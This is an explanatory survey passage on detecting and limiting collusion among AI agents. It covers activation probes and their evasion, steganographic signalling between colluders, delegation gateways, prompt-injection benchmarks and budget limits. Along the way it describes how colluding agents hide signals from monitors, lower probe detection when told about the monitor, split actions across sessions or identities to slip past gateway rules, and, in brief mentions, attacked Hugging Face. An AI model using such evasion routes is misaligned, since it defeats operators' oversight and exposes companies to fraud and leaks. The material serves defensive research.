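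### Outcomes and messages

Regret measures can quantify the company's financial loss, but honest mistakes cause losses too. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* therefore includes communication in its definition. A group colludes if its members have communicated, even indirectly, and then all take an action that the system's operator considers harmful. A stricter version also requires that the agents would not have acted this way without the communication. The researchers use the weaker version because testing the stricter one requires rerunning the agents with messages removed, which is often impossible.

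Neither version of the definition can establish whether the agents in the purchasing case colluded. Even if a fraudster fooled the record agent, the three agents would still have communicated through the register and the approvals and made a harmful payment. They could meet even the stricter definition, because the approval agent would have rejected the invoice without the register entry. A rerun can show that a message affected the outcome, but not whether the agent that received it was part of a scheme.

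Agents' messages sometimes reveal whether they are colluding or cooperating as permitted. In one experiment from the same paper, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers labelled 229 of 480 rounds as collusive because at least one agent approved the work anyway. A language model that read the agents' explanations found collusive reasoning in only two of those rounds, and the researchers concede that some of the approvals may have been poor judgement. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) analysed conversations from the study on which this experiment was modelled. The agents in those conversations discussed their collusion openly, and a simple classifier based on word counts detected it well. *Who Else Is In?* reports that agents can also find partners in public discussion without monitors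 noticing.

### Looking inside the models

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, here to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. Training gives a direction *d*, and an agent with activations *z* gets the score *s* = *z* · *d*. The more its activations resemble a colluder's, the higher the score.

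*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* tests such probes on NARCBench, a three-part benchmark. Each run has four agents. In half the runs, two of them have instructions to collude and a private channel for planning.

| Part | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---:|
| Core | A committee discusses a case and votes between two options | 100 |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code or framing a news story | 72 |
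| Stego | Players at a blackjack table, two of whom exchange hidden signals in ordinary conversation | 40 |

The researchers train the probe on Core and apply it unchanged to the other two parts. They then combine the four agents' scores, for example 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, into one number for the group.

| Method | How it combines the readings |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | Takes the highest score, 3.0 |
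| Deception Split | Subtracts the mean of the two lowest scores from the mean of the two highest: 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Gives a classifier the variance, range, split and mean of the scores |
| Sorted Concatenation | Gives a classifier all the agents' activations, ordered by score |
| Activation Alignment | Measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the scores |

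Each result is an AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random colluding run above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On Core, every method scored at least 0.91 with every model.

| Model | Transfer: best method | Transfer: worst method | Stego: best | Stego: worst |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | Deception Split, 0.88 | Activation Alignment, 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
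| Llama-3.1-70B | Asymmetry Probe, 0.93 | Activation Alignment, 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Asymmetry Probe, 0.86 | Activation Alignment, 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Activation Alignment, 0.72 | Peak Suspicion, 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The probes' Stego results are impressive because a Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from Core. But the "best" columns overstate the probes' performance, since an auditor has to choose a method before knowing which one will work. On Transfer, for example, Activation Alignment was the worst choice for three models and the best for the fourth.

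A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most colluding runs when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama-3.1-70B on Transfer, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and this figure is rough because Transfer has only 36 honest runs. Detection also weakened in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best AUROC for Qwen3-32B was 0.64 on Transfer, though it remained almost perfect on Stego.

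### Why no single method is best

If the auditor knew exactly how likely a set of scores *x* is in an honest group, *p*₀(*x*), and in a colluding one, *p*₁(*x*), her best test would be to raise an alarm when *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate would catch more collusion.

In practice she doesn't know which agents are colluding or how much collusion affects their scores. Four agents can form 2⁴ − 4 − 1 = 11 groups of two or more, and each group has its own *p*₁. She can use the largest of the 11 ratios or their average, but neither is guaranteed to be best.

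Peak Suspicion is equivalent to using the largest ratio if collusion raises one agent's score, and Deception Split is equivalent to it if collusion raises two scores equally. Both results assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed, which is doubtful for agents that read each other's messages. The auditor should look at the highest score over time if agents collude rarely but leave a strong signal, and add up the scores if the signal is weak but constant. The researchers know of no test that is best in every case, but they don't prove that none exists.

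### Three ways to overrate a detector

In NARCBench, every colluder is instructed to collude and no honest agent is. Mohsin and Rahman suspected that probes were detecting the instruction instead of the agent's decision. They ran 2,500 committee discussions based on the Core scenarios, with three to eight agents, and added control groups that resemble colluders in some way.

| Control group | What its members receive |
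|---|---|
| Refusers | The collusion instruction, plus a note that they have decided not to go along |
| Honest coordinators | An extra instruction with an honest motive, and a private channel |
| Open preference | A preference for the colluders' option that they are free to disclose |
| Cost pressure | A public message that favours the colluders' option on grounds of cost |

Mohsin and Rahman found three pitfalls, one of which is that detectors can pick up the result of collusion instead of the collusion itself. NARCBench scores Core runs after the vote and keeps only colluding runs in which the scheme worked, so the votes reveal which groups colluded. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote and caught nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, whether or not it succeeds. Of their 1,000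 attempts, 412 succeeded, meaning that every colluder voted for the chosen option. The head of purchasing would also want to know about failed attempts, such as when the record agent proposes a fraud and the approval agent refuses.

A probe may also detect the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. A probe trained by NARCBench's method couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with the control groups as honest examples, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they removed the instruction from the text and scored the same messages again, its AUROC fell to 0.61. With two other models and a code-review task, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Their probe also flagged 59% of the groups that were told to collude but never did. The NARCBench researchers count success on new tasks as evidence against this problem,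 but the colluders in those tasks were also told to collude.

Comparing a probe with a monitor that reads only the public discussion can also mislead, because the probe may have access to information that the discussion doesn't contain. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each agent had supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts.

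| Detector, before the vote | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---:|
| Original NARCBench probe | 7% |
| Word-based text classifier | 20% |
| Better of two language models reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained with the control groups | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

The 86% comes largely from detecting the instruction. Detecting an instruction is still useful if someone has hidden one in an email to the approval agent. If the head of purchasing can read the agent's full input, she can look for the instruction there.

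### Choices and goals without an instruction

To train the probe in the last row of the table, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction but told them they could choose whether to follow it. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Because they all received the instruction, the probe couldn't use its presence to separate the two groups. When the researchers removed the instruction from the text, the probe still distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. More training examples didn't improve its performance. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, because it had partly learned to detect private agreement, which also occurs in ordinary teamwork.

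In another test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on honest coordinators' replies, then gave both the same honest prompt, with no instruction to collude. In a pilot, agents using the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while agents using the second never did.

Both probes ranked agents from the copy with the colluding goal well above those from the honest copy, with AUROCs of 0.995 for the probe trained with control groups and 0.93 for the one trained on choices. Their alarm thresholds worked less well. The probe trained with control groups flagged every colluding group, but also 21% of the honest ones. The probe trained on choices flagged no honest groups, but only 14% of the colluding ones. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have responded to the style of the training replies rather than to a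 goal.

Evidence on collusion that agents come up with on their own is weaker still. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on the openly collusive conversations described above. In the work-checking experiment, three of the five NARCBench methods also performed at chance, and the best reached 0.73.

Agents may also try to evade a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told colluders about the monitor and asked them to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The probes also need every agent's activations, which a company renting another company's models over the internet usually can't get.

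### When a group acts as one agent

A group's behaviour can provide evidence even if its members' internal states are hidden. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as one agent if doing so correctly predicts what the group does, including how it responds when circumstances change. Suppose the head of purchasing halves one payment agent's daily limit. If the others take over its invoices so that the invented supplier receives as much as before, it makes sense to model the group as one agent trying to pay that supplier. If each agent carries on with its own work, that model predicts the group's behaviour badly.

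Formally, they compare a detailed model *M*, in which each agent appears separately, with a simpler model *M*′, in which one agent replaces the group. For every change *y* that has a counterpart in the simpler model, the two models must agree:

P(τ(*V*) in *M* after *y*) = P(*V*′ in *M*′ after ω(*y*)).

Here *V* and *V*′ are the variables of the two models, τ summarises the detailed variables, and ω translates the change into the simpler model.

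A group of agents can pursue a goal that none of its members has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a simple case that the pair acts as one agent that maximises the reward, even though neither member aims to do so.

Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. In one simulation, citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. When the median vote decided, treating each country as one agent cut the error in predicting the results by 89% compared with assuming that nothing changed. When one random citizen decided, it raised the error by 9%.

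Any behaviour fits a goal that values all outcomes equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues disregard agents whose behaviour never adapts to changes elsewhere in the model. They prove that a group can't be an adaptive agent under two conditions:

- Each member follows a fixed policy, whatever the other agents' policies and the rest of the system are like.
- The simpler model preserves every distinction between the inputs to the group's decision.

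The proof also requires every possible change in the simpler model to correspond to one in the detailed model. Three fixed scripts that always apply the same checks would meet the first condition. How that condition applies to language models is less clear, since their weights stay fixed while they work but their behaviour depends on what they read.

Agents can act as one without colluding. If the purchasing agents work well together, they act like a single agent whose goal is to pay genuine suppliers. The auditor therefore has to identify the group's goal and compare it with what the head of purchasing wants. Acting as one is a warning sign in itself only where agents are supposed to oppose each other, as when two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest this application but don't test their method on language models.

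### How many alarms are right

As in the Android example, most alarms are false if collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 groups of agents collude, and a detector catches 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It catches 90 of the 100 colluding groups and also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general, if a fraction π of groups collude, the detector catches a fraction *r* of them and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of correct alarms is

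π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

If 1% of cases involve collusion (π = 1%), about 31% of the alarms from the probe trained on agents' choices would be correct. A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would raise that to about 71%, but at that threshold the probe caught only 24% of collusion attempts.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of falsely flagging an honest group, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes a remedy but leaves testing it to future work. At each check, the auditor converts the evidence into a factor that averages at most 1 for an honest group, then multiplies it by the factors from earlier checks. If she raises an alarm only when the product reaches 20, an honest group has at most a 5% chance of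 triggering it, however long she watches. For example, factors of 3 at each of the first three checks would raise an alarm, since their product is 27.

Checking only groups flagged by their permissions can help much more. The table applies the original detector to 10,000 groups, 100 of which collude.

| Groups checked | Colluding groups caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
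| All 10,000 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 flagged, including all 100 that collude | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1,000 flagged, including 50 that collude | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 1,000 chosen at random, including 10 that collude | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1,000 flagged, including all 100 that collude, with 20% false alarms | 90 | 180 | 33% |

The rise to 67% assumes that the flagged groups include all the colluding ones, and that the detector works as well on flagged groups as on others. The first assumption fails if agents gain access or open channels that the auditor doesn't know about, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A detector limited to flagged groups would never check such agents. The second assumption is doubtful because flagging by permissions and shared channels tends to select agents that work closely together, which are also the most likely to resemble the honest coordinators that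 set off Mohsin and Rahman's probe.

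## What does narrowing authority at each delegation limit?

Agents with less authority can do less harm by colluding, whether or not anyone detects the collusion. Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on some or all of its authority but never more. If the approval agent can't make payments, a sub-agent it starts can't make them either.

### A rule from the 1960s

Attenuation, the narrowing of authority at each delegation, comes from capability security. A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource, such as a file, together with the right to use it in certain ways. A program can use only the resources for which it has capabilities. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to a 1966 design for an operating system at MIT. In that design, a program could start another program with no capabilities and then give it copies of only those on the first program's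 own list. This let a programmer test faulty code without risking the rest of her files. In 1967, a group at the University of Chicago began work on a machine, never finished, that had an operation for making a version of a capability with fewer rights.

Designs for AI agents apply the rule to more than files. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a grant specifies a purpose, data labels, operations, destinations for data and how many further delegations are allowed. An orchestrator that may summarise a confidential contract, for the user or for internal use, can start a formatting agent that may send text only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software refuses the grant. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives a short proof that, in longer chains, the last delegate's permissions are a subset of the first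 delegator's if each delegate's permissions are a subset of its own delegator's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing authority at each delegation as a design intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

The subset rule doesn't settle what happens when a delegator later loses authority, so Khan and Syed let the policy suspend a delegate's permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe an older solution in *Capability Myths Demolished*. Alice keeps the capability and gives Bob a forwarder that passes his requests to the resource. When she disconnects the forwarder, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he shared it with.

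More seriously, attenuation limits permissions but not authority. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of Alice, who has permission to read a password file, and Bob, who does not. Alice sends Bob copies of the text. She has not delegated her permission, so there is no grant to narrow. A designer can prevent this by leaving Alice and Bob unconnected, but agents that share an inbox are already connected.

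### Combining two scopes

In *Bounded Agents*, Xabier Muruaga supplements attenuation with a budget that carries over from one agent to the next and rules about combinations of actions. Both apply within a session, which covers one task and all the agents that work on it. A gateway outside the models checks every request and keeps the session's records, so no agent can edit them.

An agent's scope is *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle and *X* the pairs of actions that must not both occur in the session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope for the new agent's role:

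*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and it is subject to every prohibition that appears in either. This rule would apply, for example, if the approval agent started a sub-agent to query suppliers about unclear invoices.

| Part of the scope | Approval agent | Sub-agent's role | Sub-agent's actual scope |
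|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Inbox, register, approvals | Inbox, register, web | Inbox, register |
| Actions | Read, approve, email | Read, email, search | Read, email |
| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Public, internal | Internal |
| Forbidden pairs | Approve and email | Search and email | Approve and email; search and email |

The sub-agent can neither approve nor search, so it cannot break either prohibition on its own. Muruaga treats such leftover pairs as having no effect, but they matter when several agents share a session.

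The six ceilings in each session's budget, which can only fall along the chain, apply to:

- the depth of delegation;
- the cumulative blast radius, a running total of damage scores for the resources used;
- irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- combinations across domains;
- computing cost.

### Why reachable damage can't grow along a chain

Muruaga measures blast radius by giving each resource *r* a score, blast(*r*), from 0 to 1, whereas Parisel measures distance between resources. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to undo and 20% on how sensitive the data is. For illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and an email to an outsider 0.78.

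An agent can reach a resource if the resource is in its scope and the score fits within what is left of its budget. For the agent at position *i* in the chain, the reachable set is

BR(*i*) = {*r* in *R*ᵢ : blast(*r*) ≤ ceilingᵢ − usedᵢ}.

Muruaga's first theorem states that BR(*i*) is always a subset of BR(*i* − 1). The proof compares an agent with its delegator:

1. The agent's resources are a subset of its delegator's, because the gateway took an intersection.
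2. The agent's ceiling is no higher than its delegator's.
3. The agent starts with everything its delegator has already used counted against it, so its "used" figure is at least as high.
4. The agent therefore has no more budget left than its delegator, and any resource that fits within its remaining budget also fits within its delegator's.
5. By steps 1 and 4, the delegator can reach everything the agent can. The same argument applies at every further delegation.

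Muruaga suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation. Suppose an orchestrator starts with a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.2. Suppose also that the orchestrator and the agents below it each have all four example resources in scope.

| Agent | Ceiling | Used | Left | Within reach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Orchestrator | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | All four |
| Sub-agent | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Calendar entry, team document |
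| The sub-agent's own sub-agent | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.29 | Calendar entry |

The theorem does not require this decline. If every agent got the same scope and ceiling as its delegator, the reachable set would stay the same at every delegation, and a compromised agent at the end of the chain could do as much as the first agent.

The third step must also hold after the delegation. If the orchestrator later uses the customer record, it has 0.08 left. A gateway that copied the "used" figure only at delegation would leave the sub-agent with 0.50, so the sub-agent could edit a team document that the orchestrator no longer could. The gateway therefore also has to add the orchestrator's later use to the sub-agent's "used" figure.

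A score is assigned to a resource regardless of how an agent uses it, so a payment of 10 from a company account would have the same score as a payment of 10,000. The theorem limits which resources an agent can reach, so limiting how much money it spends requires a separate count.

### Checking an action against earlier ones

An agent that may read confidential documents and may send email can leak a document without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's remedy is composition closure, in which the gateway checks each request against the actions already taken in the session.

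To enforce rules about pairs of actions, the gateway records the action types used so far. If the policy forbids combining reading with sending outside the company in one session, the gateway refuses whichever comes second. Muruaga's second theorem follows from this. If a harmful outcome requires two actions that the policy forbids together, it can't occur, because the gateway will have recorded the first action by the time an agent requests the second.

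An agent can sometimes get around a ban on a pair of actions by adding a step. It might read a document, write its contents into a new file and send that file through an internal channel. The policy may allow any two of these actions together, so Muruaga also lets the policy forbid ordered sequences of three or more. The gateway records the order of actions and refuses one that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if other actions came in between. Because the gateway compares types of action and not contents, it would also refuse to let an agent read a document, write an unrelated note and send that note to a colleague.

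Legitimate tasks sometimes require a forbidden pair of actions. The person who starts a session can lift the prohibition for that session by declaring a task that explicitly needs both actions. An agent can't change this declaration later, and no declaration can lift a prohibition on a sequence of three or more actions.

### The Chinese Wall

Basing access on a user's history is a much older idea. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule for financial analysts who advise competing companies. Each company's files form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files she has already opened, or to a class in which she has opened nothing.

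A new analyst can therefore start with any company's files. Once she opens one oil company's files, she cannot open a competing oil company's, but she can still open the files of any one bank. Under this rule, a firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts.

Two analysts can defeat this rule together. One has access to Oil Company A and a bank, and the other has access to Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies A's information into the bank's files, the second can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule for writing: an analyst may not write to one company's dataset if she can read confidential information in another's. This stops the leak through the bank's files, but the analysts can still share information in conversation. The rule is also very strict, and *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) proposes a version in which conflicts of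 interest change as information moves.

Brewer and Nash restrict whose data someone may see, while Muruaga restricts which types of action may occur together. In Brewer and Nash's scheme, an analyst's history never expires, but Muruaga's composition closure starts each new session with an empty record. Brewer and Nash warn that the history must be kept for each user, not for each combination of user and program, because an analyst could otherwise open both oil companies' files by using two programs. Agents that can start new sessions can get around composition closure in a similar way.

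### What the guarantee needs

Muruaga's second theorem requires a complete list of forbidden combinations. If agents can produce the same harm in several ways, the list has to block each way. The theorem also requires the policy's author to assign every tool to the right type of action.

Second, the gateway must admit requests one at a time. Suppose one agent asks to read a confidential file while another asks to send an email. If the gateway checks both requests before recording either, it finds no conflicting earlier action and allows both.

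Muruaga measures how much an incomplete list weakens the gateway's protection on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which text from a tool contains a malicious instruction. The software assumes that the agent has obeyed the instruction, rather than having a model decide, and checks only whether the gateway would block the attacker's tool. Every attack therefore succeeds when there is no gateway.

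| Attack | No gateway | Complete list | One forbidden pair missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

The complete list has only eight forbidden pairs, so omitting one can matter a great deal. Most direct harm takes a single permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person, so even the full list doesn't prevent it.

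The gateway can also fail when tools are labelled wrongly. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it blocked all 200 disruptive attacks but only 140 of 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used two data-export tools that the test software had labelled "write" instead of "send outside".

### Results with working agents

In the third benchmark, AgentDojo, agents work through office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while attackers try to redirect them. To test the gateway separately from the model's own resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call in 609 combinations of task and attack.

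| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Composition closure accounts for much of the first row. The other two rows depend on a check that each action fits the declared task, and the theorems don't cover that check. Of the eighteen attacks that succeeded, fourteen used the same type of action as the honest task. The other four deleted files because the list didn't forbid reading and deleting in one session, although it covered every harmful outcome that Muruaga had identified for office tasks. A list can therefore be complete by this measure and still leave out something harmful.

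The gateway also blocks honest work. Muruaga measured this on 949 combinations of task and attack, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In strict mode, the gateway refuses any action that needs a person's approval. In interactive mode, a simulated person approves the action if nothing else blocks it.

| Domain | Tasks completed without the gateway | Strict mode | Interactive mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
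| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in strict mode and 8.6 in interactive mode. The simulated person responds immediately and at no cost, but a real company would also have to pay for the time its staff spent on approvals. The check itself takes under a quarter of a millisecond for 99% of decisions on an idle laptop processor, not counting network delays.

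These results are mainly evidence about single agents. In a matched comparison on AgentDojo, Progent, a system that controls which tools an agent may use, also reduced attack success to 0% with hand-written policies and completed about as many tasks. The evidence about delegation comes from 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, and every scenario gave the expected result. Muruaga wrote these scenarios and 23 further attacks designed to get around the gateway. No outside team attacked the system, and no company has reported results from using it.

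### What a group can still do

Muruaga mainly considers an attacker who has taken over one party, such as a sub-agent, an orchestrator or a tool server. Muruaga argues that both theorems still hold within a session when two or more parties are compromised, so the remaining danger is coordination between sessions. The theorems do hold as stated, but they imply less about groups than one might expect. Muruaga doesn't work out the consequences for collusion, though several follow from the paper's definitions.

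Agents below the same orchestrator can't combine their permissions to exceed the orchestrator's own. Since every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, they can't use delegated permissions alone to reach a forbidden outcome that the orchestrator couldn't reach with all of its own. But this doesn't protect the purchasing department, where the five agents' common delegator is the head of purchasing. She can add suppliers, approve invoices and make payments, so her agents' combined permissions can cover every step of the fraud. The argument also fails if agents find login details elsewhere, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

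The first theorem compares an agent only with those above it in the same chain, so it doesn't limit how much a group uses in total. Narrowing authority doesn't divide it among sub-agents, so an orchestrator can give the same permission to any number of them. Suppose an orchestrator with 0.80 left starts three sub-agents, each with 0.50 left. If each edits a different team document with a score of 0.40, the total is 1.20, which exceeds the orchestrator's 0.80 even though every sub-agent stayed within its own limit and none could reach anything the orchestrator couldn't. To cap the total, the gateway would also have to count what each sub-agent uses against the others' limits.

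Composition closure does more against collusion, because the gateway can record the actions of all agents in a session together. If the record agent has added a supplier, the gateway can refuse a payment agent's request to pay, even though neither agent would have done both. This makes the leftover prohibitions useful, so a payment agent that can't add suppliers should still inherit the rule against adding a supplier and making a payment in the same session.

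The head of purchasing has to put the rule in the scope from which all five agents inherit. If she puts it only in the record agent's scope, the record agent can add the supplier first, and the gateway will then check the payment against the payment agent's scope, which doesn't include the rule.

Agents can avoid this rule by splitting the work between sessions. When Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another, the gateway allowed it, as expected from its design. In the purchasing department, the record agent could register the invented supplier in one session and a payment agent could pay it in another. Muruaga lists tracking across sessions as future work. The agents in the OpenAI incident would have been hard to control with this rule, since each was working on its own task and would presumably have had its own session.

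The head of purchasing could run the whole department as one long session, but then the first new supplier would block all later payments, even those to suppliers the company has used for years, because the gateway records that someone added a supplier but not which one. She could add a separate check that compares the names and blocks only payments to suppliers registered in the same session. But a genuine new supplier goes through the same three steps as an invented one, so the check would stop payments to both until a person reviewed them.

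## Should a limit belong to the agent or to the resource?

If the head of purchasing doesn't want a person to review every new supplier, she can still limit losses from fraud. Her current budgets are all agent-scoped and let each payment agent pay out up to 1,000 a day. A resource-scoped budget would cap the total paid from the account each day, whichever agents make the payments.

### How the limits add up

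If *n* agents may each use up to *b* of a resource, together they can use up to *n* × *b*, and each additional agent raises that maximum by *b*. If the resource also has its own limit *B*, together they can use at most the smaller of *B* and *n* × *b*. The table applies this to payment agents with a limit of 1,000 each.

| Payment agents in the group | Most they can pay in a day with agent limits only | With an account limit of 1,500 as well |
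|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,500 |

The account limit works the same way whether the agents agreed on a fraud, drifted into one or all believed the same forged invoice. The head of purchasing also doesn't need to know which agents can communicate. But the limit works only if every payment goes through the software that keeps the count, so an agent that found the company's bank login could get around it.

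Genuine payments also count toward the limit, so she can't set it below what the department needs. If genuine invoices come to 1,200 a day and the limit is 1,500, the group could take 300 on top of the genuine payments, or the full 1,500 if the approval agent holds back the genuine invoices.

The total that agents can take grows with the number of accounts and days, as well as the number of agents. If the company opened a second account with the same limit, three payment agents with access to both could again take 3,000 a day. Even with one account, a group that never exceeded 1,500 a day could take 30,000 over 20 working days. A monthly limit of 26,000 across all accounts would cover the 24,000 of genuine invoices and reduce how much the agents could take by using more accounts or spreading payments over more days.

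### Sub-agents and copied identities

The ceilings in *Bounded Agents* don't cap the total that one orchestrator's sub-agents use. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents consume, solves this by dividing a parent agent's budget among its sub-agents. If an orchestrator with a limit of 1,000 starts five sub-agents, each might get 200 instead of another 1,000. The orchestrator's limit then covers everything below it, but a second orchestrator with its own limit of 1,000 could still draw on the same account.

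Agents can also get around individual limits by passing work to other agents. During the July 2026 incident, the founder of the message board passed its project to an agent with more budget left, so a cap on each agent's computing did not limit the project's total computing.

In an open system, one person can register many agents under different names. Security researchers call these Sybil identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, limits the influence of each new identity. But creating an identity takes almost no resources, so an attacker with thousands of them could still outweigh established agents.

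A limit is harder to get around by creating more identities if it applies to something scarce. Tor, a network for anonymous communication, relies on computers called relays, and its directory authorities accept a limited number of relays per IPv4 address. According to *Identity Amortization* (2026), this number was 2 until February 2023 and rose in two steps to 8 by the end of June. An attacker who wanted 80 relays would have needed 40 addresses under the old limit and 10 under the new one, however many names the relays had.

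*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies a similar idea to markets where anyone can register an agent and sell services. It uses a graph in which each arrow has a capacity, the amount of money one agent's trust in another can support. A payment needs one or more paths with enough combined free capacity, and the software reserves that capacity until the payer reports on the service. A positive or neutral report frees the capacity, and a negative one removes it permanently.

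Suppose only two arrows lead from honest agents to a fraudster's identities, and each arrow has a capacity of 10. The fraudster can add thousands of identities and give them capacities of 1,000 towards each other, but honest agents never have more than 20 at risk at once, because every payment must cross one of the two arrows. In simulations with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the money at risk stayed within this kind of bound. However, the bound doesn't help an honest agent decide whom to trust, and it rises whenever honest agents extend more capacity to the fraudster.

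### Payments split to stay under a threshold

An approval threshold applies to a single action, so agents can get around it by taking several smaller ones. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is below the approval threshold, but together they cost $270, which exceeds the daily limit. A program that checks purchases one at a time doesn't detect this.

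A daily count for each agent would catch this. But if three agents made one purchase each, each agent's total would be only $90. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, also warns that colluding agents can spread actions across identities while each follows its own rules.

The total therefore has to be kept for something the payments share. If three payment agents each paid 900 towards a 2,700 invoice to avoid needing the head of purchasing's approval, a total per invoice would catch them. If they used three invoices from one supplier, she would need a total per supplier, and if they invented three suppliers, only a total for the whole account would include all the payments. She couldn't tell from the account total whether someone had split a payment or three genuine bills had arrived on the same day, so the narrower totals are still useful for spotting evasion.

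The software also has to check the total at the right time. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the customer passes. A later document adds $75,000, but the system issues a quote automatically without repeating the check. Payment software should add each new payment to the running total before it releases the money, which is harder when several agents pay at once.

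### Budgets for privacy

Researchers have studied the choice between the two kinds of limit most precisely in differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Suppose a hospital answers analysts' questions about its patients and adds random noise to each answer. Let *D* and *D*′ be any two databases that differ in one patient's record. A method *M* of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every set *O* of possible answers,

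Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*].

The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an answer with the patient's record and the probability of the same answer without it. ε is the upper limit on this loss, though many systems also allow a small probability δ that the limit fails. With ε = 0.5, an answer is at most 1.65 times as likely with the record as without it. An analyst who knew everything else in the database and was initially 50% sure that the patient was included could become at most 62% sure.

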